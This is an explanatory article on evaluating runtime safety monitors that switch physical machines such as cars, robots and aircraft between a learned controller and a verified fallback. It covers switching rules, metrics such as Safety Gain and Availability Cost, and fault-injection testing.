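# Evaluating runtime safety monitors that switch between a learned controller and a safe fallback

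## How does a monitor switch between a learned controller and a fallback?

A runtime safety monitor is a program that checks a running machine's behaviour and hands control to a simpler, safer controller when the machine gets close to danger. Engineers build these monitors into robots, vehicles, aircraft and industrial plant whose main controller nobody can fully verify. The controller is the software that reads the sensors and sets the motors, brakes or valves, usually many times a second. A neural network may do this better than any software an engineer could write by hand, but it is usually too complex to prove safe. A monitor lets engineers use the network without that proof. The field is called runtime assurance.

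The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts. The learned controller runs the machine in normal operation. The fallback controller performs less well, but it is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the machine safe, provided it takes over in time. The monitor selects which controller's command reaches the machine, once in every control period (the fixed interval between two commands). *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the monitor passes on all the learned controller's commands while the machine stays in the region where the fallback could still keep it safe, and switches to the fallback when the machine is about to leave that region.

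The safety argument therefore does not depend on how the learned controller works. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that engineers can change the main controller without repeating the safety verification. They add that designers still need some confidence in the main controller to begin with.

Papers use different names for the same roles. Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use the terms advanced controller, baseline controller and decision module. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, also use "decision module" but call the controllers high-performance and high-assurance. Hobbs and colleagues call them primary and backup. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) uses complex controller,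 safety controller and, for the monitor, supervisory controller.

### Where the design came from

Simplex began as a way to update factory software without stopping the factory. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that improved a production process but could not get the improvement installed. The line manager refused because the last attempt to modify the control code had brought down the whole process.

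The standard protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and take the majority's output. This does not protect against design errors, because every copy contains them. It also makes upgrades difficult, because a new version on a minority of the computers has no effect, and a faulty new version on the majority brings the system down. Sha and colleagues instead proposed pairing programs that can give different outputs as long as they meet the same safety requirements. A trusted "safety controller" could then back up an experimental one. They demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it, and invited visitors to insert bugs into the control software while it ran. They reported that visitors could improve the control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*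 (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the scheme to a process for depositing thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

Sha later summed up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity", the title of a 2001 article. Crenshaw (2008) describes the design in that article as switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance subsystem. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program with a proof of correctness and a fast one without. A small checker can confirm that the fast program's output is in order, and if the output is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting instead. Control is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a single command is correct. The monitor can instead check whether the command leads to a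 state that the simple controller can still handle.

Sha finds the same principle in the Boeing 777, where a secondary controller based on the well-tried control laws of the 747 backs up the sophisticated flight software. The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, an automatic collision-avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, with less than 3,000 feet left. Neural networks were added to the scheme later, as another kind of controller that nobody could verify. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the scheme from control to perception.

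### Recoverable states

A monitor must identify which states are safe, and a state can be unsafe even if no accident has happened yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has hit nothing but cannot stop in time. They distinguish the constraint set from the safe set. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no safety rule, and the safe set contains only those states in the constraint set from which the system can stay within the rules indefinitely.

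A recoverable state is one from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. Which states are recoverable depends on the fallback, since one that can brake and steer can recover from some states where braking alone would fail. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines the "maximal safe set" as all the states from which at least one control policy could maintain safety. A real fallback may work from only some of these states, and the region that engineers can verify is often smaller still because their calculations are conservative.

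Phan and colleagues define the switching condition formally. Let s be the current state, a the learned controller's proposed command, β(s) the command the fallback would give, and f(s, a) the state one control period after a is applied in s. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the fallback never leaves, meaning that if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R. The monitor must make the forward switch, from the learned controller to the fallback, whenever f(s, a) is outside R.

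The monitor therefore tests whether the next state will be in R, because once the present state is outside R, the fallback cannot recover. Phan and colleagues list three ways to do this. The monitor can simulate one period ahead, if the machine behaves predictably. It can compute every state the machine might reach within the period. Or it can shrink R in advance by the furthest the state could move in one period, and switch as soon as the present state leaves the smaller region.

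### A car, an obstacle and two thresholds

For example, suppose a car with a top speed of 10 m/s is heading toward a stationary obstacle, and its fallback controller only brakes, at 5 m/s². A vehicle braking at rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before stopping, the formula Phan and colleagues use for a ground rover. At top speed, this car needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop.

Now let the monitor decide every 0.1 s. The car may travel 1 m between decisions. If the monitor finds a gap of 10.5 m and leaves the learned controller in charge, the next decision may come at 9.5 m, and the car will then hit the obstacle at a little over 2 m/s however promptly the fallback brakes. The monitor must therefore switch at 11 m, which is the braking distance plus one period's travel. (This leaves nothing over for sensor error or for brakes that take a moment to bite.)

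A fixed switching threshold of 11 m suits a car at full speed, but at 5 m/s the same car stops in 2.5 m, so the monitor would brake long before it had to. A finer rule adjusts the threshold to the car's speed by comparing the gap with v²/(2a) + vT, where v is the speed, a is the braking deceleration and T is the control period. At 5 m/s the threshold is 3 m, assuming that the car cannot speed up within the period.

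The finer rule can also cause chattering, which is rapid switching near a threshold. Suppose the car reaches the 11 m mark at 10 m/s and the fallback brakes for one period. The speed drops to 9.5 m/s and the gap to 10.025 m, but the rule now requires only 9.975 m, so the monitor gives control back to the learned controller. The learned controller holds its speed, and one period later the monitor has to switch to the fallback again.

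The usual fix is hysteresis, which sets a stricter threshold for returning control to the learned controller than for switching to the fallback. For example, the car's monitor could switch to the fallback when the obstacle is 11 m away and switch back only when the gap reaches 15 m. The fallback would then brake the car to a stop about a metre from the obstacle and keep control until someone had moved the obstacle or the car and the gap had grown to 15 m. At 13 m, the learned controller would be in charge on the first approach, and the fallback would be in charge after an intervention.

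Real systems use the same method in more dimensions. Phan and colleagues return control to the learned controller either when the state is a set distance inside the switching boundary, or when a simulation of the learned controller shows no switch to the fallback within the next T steps. They found that the exact distance or number of steps mattered little in their experiments. Jäger and colleagues wait until the robot has entered a core region around its intended path, which they shrink by a "hysteresis ratio" between 0 and 1.

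The time that a system spends in one mode before the next switch is its dwell time. In the chattering car it is a single control period, 0.1 s. Designers can also impose a minimum dwell time, so that the monitor may not switch again until the system has had time to settle. (Jäger and colleagues use "maximum dwell time" for something else, the longest that a fallback needs to bring the robot back to the core region.)

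### Three switching rules

The car's monitor used a formula for the recoverable region. Most machines have no such formula, so their designers have to find the region's boundary another way.

One way is to compute, before the machine runs, a region of states from which the fallback provably recovers. In operation, the monitor only checks whether the predicted state lies inside it. The region is often an ellipsoid, the set of states x for which xᵀPx ≤ c, where the matrix P sets its shape and c its size. The check takes almost no time, but a single stored region has to hold under all the conditions it covers, so it tends to be too small and the monitor switches too early. Jäger and colleagues reduce this problem by storing separate regions for different path curvatures and combining, at runtime, only those that apply to the stretch ahead. On their mobile robot, the monitor's decision took 0.028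 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, under a tenth of the control period. Maderbacher and colleagues expand the region during operation. After a switch to the fallback, they check whether the fallback could have recovered from the state the learned controller was heading for. If so, the monitor does not intervene there again.

A monitor can also compute reachability online, calculating the set of all states the machine could reach over a short horizon. It switches if that set includes an unsafe state or extends beyond the region where the fallback can keep the machine safe. Because the calculation starts from the machine's actual state, it can permit more than a stored region does. In *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design*, combining stored results with online computation more than doubled the verifiable region for an inverted pendulum, and the method ran on small embedded processors.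 Llanes, Abate and Coogan, in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, compute the reachable set under the backup controller at each time step to keep two drones from colliding. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) replaces advance verification of the fallback with more extensive runtime checks, so even a neural network can serve as the fallback. Computation time limits this approach. As Jäger and colleagues note, tight calculations for nonlinear systems are usually too slow to run online, looser ones accumulate error and cause premature switches, and a calculation that misses its deadline leaves the monitor without a valid answer.

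Both methods need a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings. For dangers that are harder to model, such as a camera system misreading a scene, designers can use a learned risk score. A trained model computes the score from recent sensor data or a measure of the learned controller's uncertainty, and the monitor switches when the score passes a threshold. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose calibrating such thresholds by testing the system near its known failures. They say that a threshold found this way is empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee, and should supplement verified safety constraints. That seems right, because a score can detect dangers that the equations leave out, but its value depends on how often and how early its warnings prove correct.

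### Correcting or mixing instead of switching

A full switch replaces the learned controller's command entirely, while a safety filter, in the narrow sense, changes it only as much as safety requires. If the learned controller commands acceleration when the car must brake at least gently to stay recoverable, the filter brakes gently, whereas a switch would apply the fallback's full 5 m/s² of braking. Hsu and colleagues use "safety filter" for the whole family of methods, including Simplex, and describe the ideal as a filter that overrides only actions that would immediately take the system out of the maximal safe set. Filters can chatter too. Jäger and colleagues warn that small fluctuations near the boundary can repeatedly turn the correction on and off, which wears out actuators. Many filters also have to solve an optimisation problem in every control period.

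Blending sends the machine (1 − σ) times the learned controller's command plus σ times the fallback's, where the weight σ rises from 0 to 1 as danger nears. When σ is 0.5, a command to accelerate at 2 m/s² and a fallback command to brake at 5 m/s² combine into braking at 1.5 m/s². The handover is smooth, but mixing two sensible commands can produce a bad one. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the machine straight at it. Jäger and colleagues cite this cancellation as one reason blended systems are hard to certify.

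Designers can combine the methods. Zheng and colleagues suggest restricting individual actions when a violation is local and switching fully to the fallback when the assumptions behind the learned controller no longer hold.

### Four ways to fail

A monitor can switch too late to prevent an accident that the fallback could have prevented by taking over earlier. In the example car, this would happen with a threshold of 10 m. It would also happen with the correct threshold of 11 m if worn brakes slowed the car at only 4 m/s², because the car would then need 12.5 m to stop. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha designed their variant for physical failures like this, which change how the machine responds, so the original design may no longer work.

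A monitor can also switch needlessly, when the learned controller would have stayed safe without the switch. Raising the distance threshold makes late switches less likely but needless ones more likely. At the extreme, the machine does nothing, like the robot Hsu and colleagues imagine, which avoids all collisions by never moving.

A monitor may apply its rule correctly at every decision and still switch too often, causing chattering like that of the car at 11 m.

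Finally, the monitor may never return control to the learned controller. According to Phan and colleagues, traditional Simplex was designed so that the fallback stayed in control permanently after a forward switch. That is tolerable for a faulty software upgrade, which engineers can withdraw and repair while the old controller keeps the plant running. But a delivery robot whose fallback only brakes would remain stopped until someone retrieved it.

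## When is a switch in proportion to the danger?

A monitor that switches between two controllers always applies one or the other in full, so the example car gets either the learned controller's command or full braking. Over many trips, the response can still be in proportion to the danger, because the monitor controls when the fallback takes over, how often and for how long. The response is in proportion when four conditions hold: the fallback is in control more as danger grows, takes over early enough to prevent harm, seldom takes over when there is no danger, and gives control back once the danger has passed.

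The field has no standard definition of proportionate switching, and these conditions only combine different researchers' requirements for a monitor. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, want an evaluation to show that the system never reaches a safety-critical state, that it stays highly available for its mission, and that the monitor runs within the hardware's limits. They also found that researchers choose test data and measures to suit their own applications, which makes monitors hard to compare. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, write that a monitor should ideally intervene only when necessary.

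A switch that breaks this rule is a needless intervention, and a needed switch that comes too late or never happens is a missed intervention. To count either, an evaluator needs a standard of danger that is independent of the monitor.

### Three standards of danger

One standard counts a switch as necessary when the learned controller's next command would take the machine out of the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can keep it safe. An evaluator with a good model of the machine can check this for each state in the log of an ordinary run. The evaluator doesn't need to compute the region in advance, because they can simulate the fallback from each logged state.

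However, the learned controller may be able to do things the fallback can't. Suppose the example car reaches the 11 m mark at full speed and the learned controller is about to steer around the obstacle. The fallback can only brake, so the monitor has to switch, even though the car would have been safe without the switch. The evaluation also becomes circular if the evaluator takes the region from the monitor's own calculations, because the monitor will then pass however wrong those calculations are. With worn brakes, for example, a switch at 11 m comes too late, but it looks correct to an evaluator who assumes the brakes are sound.

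Time to violation is how long the machine has before it breaks a safety rule if it carries on as it is. A car 10 m from an obstacle and moving at 10 m/s has one second. Because this measure is graded, an evaluator can use it to check whether the fallback is in control more as danger grows. But the same time can mean different amounts of danger. Braking at 5 m/s², the car needs at least 1 s of warning at 10 m/s and only 0.5 s at 5 m/s, so a switch with 0.8 s left is too late at the higher speed and in good time at the lower one. (How far ahead a monitor can give a correct warning, its lead time, is a separate question.)

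The last standard is what the learned controller would have done if left alone. Only this standard directly settles whether an intervention was needless. It can overrate the learned controller, since a car that would have missed a pedestrian by a centimetre counts as safe. A switch can therefore be the right decision given the information available to the monitor and still prove needless. It seems best to judge the monitor's decisions by the recoverable region, and their effects by what would have happened without them.

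### Why the log is not enough

Suppose a log shows that the car braked 11 m from an obstacle and stopped a metre short of it. The log doesn't show whether the learned controller would have hit the obstacle or steered around it, because once the fallback takes over, its commands affect everything that follows, including the car's speed and position and the behaviour of nearby drivers. If a monitor prevents every crash, a reader of its log could therefore mistake every intervention for a false alarm.

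Paired runs solve this problem. The evaluator runs the same scenario twice in a simulator, once with the monitor and once without it, using the same starting state and the same random numbers for sensor noise and traffic. The runs are identical until the first switch, so any later difference is an effect of switching. According to Ferreira and colleagues, Stocco and colleagues replayed driving scenarios this way. They measured the added safety by the failures the monitor avoided, and the loss of availability by its unnecessary interventions.

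If the simulator is not deterministic, a single pair of runs shows little, so the evaluator has to run each version many times and compare the crash rates. A monitor may also switch several times in one run, and the pair then shows only the combined effect of those switches. To isolate one switch, the evaluator can copy the simulator's state at that moment and continue from it once with the switch and once without it.

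The same technique works for the other conditions. Starting the fallback two seconds earlier shows whether a crash was avoidable. Returning control two seconds earlier than the monitor did shows whether the fallback kept control longer than necessary.

Nobody can repeat a real drive under exactly the same conditions, so paired runs are mostly confined to simulation. Ferreira and colleagues point out that simulators usually differ significantly from the real world, where new threats can appear.

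### An invented test of 1,000 scenarios

The following numbers are invented. An evaluator runs each of 1,000 driving scenarios twice, once without the monitor and once with it. Without the monitor, 80 scenarios end in a crash. With the monitor, the fallback takes over in all 80 and prevents 74 of the crashes. The monitor also intervenes in 220 of the 920 harmless scenarios, and in four of these the intervention causes a crash.

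| | Safe with the monitor | Crash with the monitor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash without the monitor | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Safe without the monitor | 916 | 4 | 920 |
| Total | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |

The monitor prevents 74 crashes, fails to prevent six and causes four, so the total falls from 80 to 10. An evaluator who ran one set of scenarios with the monitor and a different set without it would see roughly this fall, but could not tell which four crashes the monitor had caused.

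Any of the six remaining crashes that an earlier switch would have prevented is a missed intervention, even though the monitor did intervene. A crash should not count against the monitor if no switch could have prevented it, for example because a pedestrian stepped out a metre in front of the car. The four new crashes might have happened because the fallback braked hard with a vehicle close behind. Ferreira and colleagues note that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway, and that handing control to a human driver can be hazardous in situations that require a fast reaction.

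The monitor intervenes 300 times, and 220 of those interventions, or 73%, are needless. It disturbs 24% of the harmless runs. If danger becomes rarer and the monitor still disturbs 24% of harmless runs, a larger share of its interventions will be needless. For example, if only eight scenarios in 1,000 would end in a crash, it would make about 237 needless interventions and eight necessary ones, so 97% would be needless. Test scenarios usually contain far more danger than ordinary driving does, so tests tend to underestimate the share of interventions that would be needless on the road.

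Even 73% is much better than chance. A monitor that picked 300 of the 1,000 runs at random would intervene in about 24 of the 80 dangerous ones and 276 of the harmless ones. Whether the invented monitor is good enough depends on the consequences of intervening. It makes about three needless interventions for each crash that it takes off the total. That is worthwhile if a needless intervention means a few seconds of braking, but it may not be if it strands a delivery robot.

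### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) define three measures for this kind of accounting. They designed the measures for monitors of perception models, which are neural networks that interpret sensor data, but the definitions also fit monitors of learned controllers.

Each measure compares returns. A return is the sum of the rewards that the system collects from the next time step to the end of the run. The safety return uses rewards for being in a safe state, and the mission return uses rewards for making progress. Let S₀(x) be the safety return that follows from an input x without the monitor, S₁(x) the safety return with it, and S*(x) the safety return if the model were perfect. Let M₀(x) and M₁(x) be the mission returns without and with the monitor, and let p(x) be the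 likelihood of x in the conditions under which the system should work. Then:

- Safety Gain = ∫ p(x) [S₁(x) − S₀(x)] dx
- Residual Hazard = ∫ p(x) [S*(x) − S₁(x)] dx
- Availability Cost = ∫ p(x) [M₀(x) − M₁(x)] dx

In practice, nobody can compute these integrals, so evaluators average over n test cases instead. Adding Safety Gain and Residual Hazard cancels S₁ and leaves the average of S* − S₀, the hazard of the system without a monitor.

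For the invented test, suppose that a run has a safety return of 1 if it ends safely and 0 if it crashes, and that a perfect controller would never crash. The Safety Gain is (990 − 920)/1,000 = 0.070 and the Residual Hazard is (1,000 − 990)/1,000 = 0.010. They add up to 0.080, the crash rate without the monitor. A Safety Gain of 0.070 could also come from a monitor that prevented 70 crashes and caused none, so evaluators should separately report how many crashes the monitor caused.

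The Availability Cost depends on whether the monitor returns control to the learned controller after an intervention. Suppose a run has a mission return of 1 if the car completes its trip undisturbed and 0 if it crashes or stops for good. Without the monitor, 920 runs score 1. If every intervention ends the trip, only the 700 undisturbed runs score 1 with the monitor, and the Availability Cost is (920 − 700)/1,000 = 0.220. If the monitor instead always returns control, and each intervention without a crash reduces the trip's value by a tenth, the 290 runs with such interventions score 0.9 each. The total with the monitor is then 961, and the Availability Cost is −0.041. The negative value means that the monitor makes the car more available, because it prevents crashes that would also have ended trips.

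### Catching errors and preventing accidents

An evaluator can also score a monitor purely as an alarm, by counting how often it goes off when the learned component is wrong. In the invented test, the alarm went off in all 80 dangerous runs. This scoring would give a Safety Gain of 0.080 and a Residual Hazard of zero, although ten runs still ended in a crash.

Guerin and colleagues found a much larger gap in a driving simulator. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car brakes if its neural network detects the pedestrian in time. The monitor stops the car when the camera image loses contrast or when detections change implausibly from one frame to the next. They ran 53 simulations with image faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. When scored on whether it caught the network's errors, the monitor had a Safety Gain of 0.187, a Residual Hazard of 0.060 and an Availability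 Cost of 0.065, which suggests that it removed three quarters of the hazard with little loss of availability. When scored on accidents, it had a Safety Gain of 0.075, a Residual Hazard of 0.075 and an Availability Cost of 0.800, so it prevented half of the accidents but took away 80% of the car's availability. Part of that loss comes from the set-up, because each run ended when the car braked and the remaining time counted as lost. The safety result also rests on only about eight accidents, or 15% of the runs.

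A monitor's alarm can do harm, for example when a drone has to make an emergency landing. The monitor checks each landing zone that the drone's network proposes, and if it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The monitor had a Safety Gain of 0.805 when scored on the unsafe zones it rejected, but 0.108 when scored on the safety of the zone where the drone came down. Guerin and colleagues explain that rejecting a good zone can be dangerous when there is no other, and the Safety Gain is sometimes negative.

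The scores also depend on which errors count as dangerous. Salvi and colleagues tested five monitors on images from real driving, including one that intervened at random. When every object that the car's network missed counted as a danger, the random monitor had the highest Safety Gain, 0.202, with an Availability Cost of 0.236. When the only dangers counted were missed cars that would lead to a collision, its Safety Gain fell to 0.0015 and its Availability Cost rose to 0.431, because most of its interventions were needless. Salvi and colleagues' own monitor had an Availability Cost of only 0.032 under this second definition, but its Safety Gain was zero.

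Small differences between these monitors may mean little. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor on the same data, but in Salvi and colleagues' first test the total ranges from 0.396 to 0.475.

### Rejecting runway images

In a more recent study, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) applied the three measures to aircraft landing. They tested monitors for a neural network that finds the runway in camera images. These monitors reject images or detections but do not switch controllers, and the test included no flight. It therefore measures how good the alarms are, but not what the aircraft would do after one.

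The study combines three monitors. The first checks that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the approach the system was designed for. The second compares four properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third compares values inside the network with those from correct detections in training. Because each image is evaluated separately, the measures are shares of all images. Safety Gain is the share on which the network is wrong and a monitor rejects the image or detection. Residual Hazard is the share on which the network is wrong and no monitor rejects either. Availability Cost is the share on which the network is right but a monitor rejects the image or detection.

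The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways. With all three monitors, the Safety Gain was 0.097, the Residual Hazard 0.105 and the Availability Cost 0.311. The monitors caught just under half of the errors, and about three in four rejections were needless. Used alone, the monitor that checked the network's internals made fewer than two needless rejections for each error it caught, while each of the others made more than three. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for deployment in safety-critical systems.

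Dario and colleagues also added fog, noise and other disturbances at three strengths, a method that fault-injection tests take further. In light fog, the network was wrong on 24% of the images, and the monitor that checks image properties rejected 40%. In the thickest fog, the network was wrong on 29% and the monitor rejected 95%. Rejections rose far out of proportion to the danger. They find this acceptable because they expect such images to be rare and because they designed the system for clear daylight. With the strongest noise, the same monitor reached a Residual Hazard of zero by rejecting every image.

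### A taxiing aircraft with a badly trained network

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an early test of a whole system, carried out by Collins Aerospace. A simulated aircraft steered along a runway or taxiway using a neural network that estimated the position of the centre line from camera images. The monitor had to keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it unnecessarily on the runway.

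The engineers deliberately trained the network badly. In one demonstration, they trained it only on morning images and had it steer at four in the afternoon. In another, they trained it only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. The monitor measured the aircraft's distance from the centre line by other means, preferably GPS. When GPS was missing or less accurate, it used a conventional vision program that detects the line, and when both were unavailable, it used acceleration measurements.

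The monitor could let the aircraft continue, slow it down or halt it, so its response could be more proportionate to the danger than a two-way switch allows. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance. It also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitor time to reduce its uncertainty, so some dangers pass without a stop. A further check on whether the camera images resembled the training data helped the aircraft resume after a temporary intervention.

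According to Ferreira and colleagues, the monitoring system prevented every runway exit that the network would have caused in the test data, which is good evidence that it acted early enough. The evidence on needless stops is weaker, because Cofer's presentation shows individual runs and doesn't report how many stops were needless. The network was also deliberately defective, which made danger common, so these runs cannot show how often the monitor would stop an aircraft whose network worked well.

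### How the F-16's designers limited nuisance activations

The system that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016 had to solve the same problem with a human as the main controller. Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground, and the US Air Force first tried to prevent this with warnings. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, identified excessive nuisance warnings as the technology's main limitation, because pilots quickly learned to ignore them.

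Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, explain why warnings tend to have this fault. A warning must come early enough for the pilot to notice it, react and manoeuvre the aircraft, and at that point the pilot often has the situation under control. An automatic system doesn't have to allow time for a human to react, so it can wait until the pilot can no longer avoid the collision, then recover the aircraft and quickly return control.

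To time the recovery, the system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled to wings level and pulled up at 5 g. It compares this path with a profile of the terrain ahead from a digital map, and starts the recovery if the two touch. This tests whether the aircraft is still in the recoverable region, where the fallback manoeuvre would clear the ground. A better prediction reduces both needless and missed activations. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that engineers later extended the protection and reduced the potential for nuisance activations by adjusting the trajectory predictions, the recovery manoeuvres, the altitude buffers and the interface with the pilot.

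The designers also ranked their requirements: first do no harm, then do not interfere with the pilot's mission, then prevent collisions. The system becomes inactive when preventing a collision might damage the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission. For example, the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that the system inhibits itself when it cannot verify its orientation sensors, because a recovery based on a wrong attitude could pull the aircraft into the ground. Griffin and colleagues report that flight tests showed the system could prevent all the F-16's past ground collisions of this kind with the landing gear up, without harming the aircraft's operational capabilities.

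That ranking suits an aircraft with a trained pilot, who usually flies safely without intervention. It suits an unverified learned controller less well, because a monitor that withdraws under uncertainty leaves the machine unprotected. Cofer's taxiing aircraft avoids part of this dilemma because its monitor can use other sensors when one becomes unreliable.

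## How do fault-injection tests work, and what have they found?

A machine that works well is seldom in danger, so its monitor seldom has to act and evaluators have little to measure. Collins Aerospace solved this problem for its taxiing aircraft by training the network badly. The general method is fault injection, in which a tester introduces a fault into a sensor, controller, actuator or communication link and observes how the monitor and the fallback respond. The tester knows when the fault was set to begin and how large it was meant to be, but still has to check that it occurred and that it put the machine in danger. Skipping either check can make a monitor look better or worse than it is.

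### Choosing the fault

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, describe a fault by its type, the condition that activates it, its duration, its severity and the hazard it is expected to cause. Their tests corrupt the high-level commands of a simulated car, for instance by making the car skip a required checkpoint. If faults can be injected in several places, the tester must also choose where, because the location determines which parts of the system fail together.

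Suppose the example car's learned controller normally starts to brake 25 m from an obstacle, at 2.5 m/s², and stops after 20 m. A tester can weaken the braking in two ways. If the fault reduces only the learned controller's brake command, the fallback can still brake at its full 5 m/s². If the fault weakens the brakes themselves, the fallback brakes badly too, and the monitor's threshold is wrong. A fault in the command therefore tests whether the monitor catches a bad controller, while a fault in the brakes tests whether the safety argument survives a change in the car. (Faults in the monitor's own measurements or timing raise problems of their own.)

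The size of a fault matters as much as its location. If the car loses 10% of the commanded braking, it stops in just over 22 m and the monitor doesn't need to switch. If it loses 40%, it would hit the obstacle at 5 m/s, and a monitor whose threshold adjusts to speed has to switch about 4.5 m from the obstacle. If the learned controller doesn't brake at all, the monitor has to switch at 11 m. Testing only the complete failure would show that the monitor can switch, but not whether it leaves the learned controller in control when the fault is harmless.

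Tsai and Hariri use mild, moderate and severe versions of each fault. In the checkpoint fault, for example, the car approaches the checkpoint late (mild), takes an inefficient detour (moderate) or bypasses the checkpoint (severe). Such labels are hard to compare across types of fault, since nobody can say whether a severe checkpoint fault is worse than a moderate sensor error. Measuring severity in a physical unit, such as newtons or seconds, makes faults comparable, but only within one type.

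The same fault can be harmless or fatal depending on when it starts. Tsai and Hariri activate faults near checkpoints, at the edges of restricted zones and where the car has little mission budget to spare, and they vary the exact timing at random. Targeting critical moments finds weak points quickly, but it overstates how often a fault would matter in ordinary driving, where most faults would start at less critical moments.

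Some faults are meaningful only partway through a task. *AgriSense* (2026) describes a guard that checks the commands to a virtual greenhouse robot. The tests first presented 90 faults in isolation, including out-of-date sensor readings, impossible commands and lost connections, and the guard rejected all of them. The tests then introduced nine more faults during missions, after the robot had begun to treat plants. The robot stopped each time and gave no further dose.

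### Runs with and without the fault

Besides the paired runs with and without the monitor, a fault-injection test needs a second pairing, with and without the fault, which makes four runs for each scenario:

| | Monitor off | Monitor on |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | How the machine normally behaves | Whether the monitor raises false alarms |
| Fault | How dangerous the fault is | Whether the monitor prevents the harm |

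The result of a faulty run with the monitor off is often not obvious, yet this is the run testers are most tempted to leave out. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) reports that only 83 of 180 faulty runs without a protective stop left the safe set. In the other 97, an alarm would have been right about the fault, but stopping the machine would have been unnecessary. None of the fault-free runs raised an alarm.

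If the tester switches the injection software off for the fault-free run, any side effect of that software appears only in the faulty runs, and the tester will blame the fault for it. A no-op control avoids this by keeping the software running but having it change nothing, for example by replacing each command with an identical one.

### Did the fault take effect?

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, developed checks for this question while testing robot arms in simulation. They tested two learned controllers without a monitor or fallback, so their results help show how to run a fault test but don't measure how well switching works. The controllers carried out six tasks, such as opening a microwave and passing a block from one arm to the other. One controller also took written instructions.

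The software could inject eight kinds of fault. It could hide an object from the camera, delete the object's name from the instruction, swap two roles in the instruction, move an object, change its friction, override the gripper, delay an arm, or make one arm let go of the block before the other was ready.

For each run, the software first checked the simulator for evidence that the requested change had happened to the right target. Depending on the fault, this evidence could be the altered image, the object's new position or a log of the commands. If the evidence was missing, the run counted as an invalid test rather than a success for the controller. The software then checked whether the controller had encountered the danger that the fault was meant to create. For example, a fault in the handover creates no danger if the run ends before the arms reach the handover. The software looked for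 safety violations only after these two checks.

Each run ended up in one of six classes:

- an infrastructure failure
- an invalid test
- a real fault that never exposed the controller to the danger
- an ordinary task failure with no safety violation
- a danger that the controller handled safely
- a safety violation

These checks keep invalid tests from being counted as passes, which would make the controllers look safer than the tests had shown. In one experiment, Tian and colleagues generated 600 random tests with almost no restrictions, and only 416 were valid. A tester who counted every attempt without a violation as a pass would have wrongly included the other 184.

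The main check of the method used 1,600 fault-injected runs, 200 for each of eight kinds of fault. All 1,600 faults took effect. The controller was exposed to the danger in 1,230 runs. It violated a safety rule in 699 of those and handled the danger safely in the other 531. The remaining 370 runs were ordinary task failures.

The violation rate is therefore 44% of all runs, or 57% of the runs in which the fault exposed the controller to danger, and the choice can change which fault looks worst. Across all runs, overriding the gripper and changing an object's friction led to violations at similar rates, 38% and 34%. Among exposed runs, the rates were 74% for the gripper fault and 41% for the friction fault, because the gripper fault exposed the controller to danger in only 103 of its 200 runs, compared with 166 for the friction fault.

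Each of the 1,600 runs also had an exact replay and a no-op control. Every replay reproduced the original run's safety-relevant behaviour, so investigators could re-examine any violation later. None of the no-op controls produced a false report of a safety failure.

The no-op controls may be weaker evidence than they seem. A run counts as a safety failure only if the controller encountered the injected danger, and a no-op run contains no injected danger, so it can never count as one. Five of the eight faults had almost the same violation rate, between 33.5% and 34%, although they were as different as a missing word and a change in friction, possibly because the controllers would have committed many of these violations without any fault. Comparing each faulty run with its no-op control, and counting every breach of a safety rule in both, would show whether this is the case.

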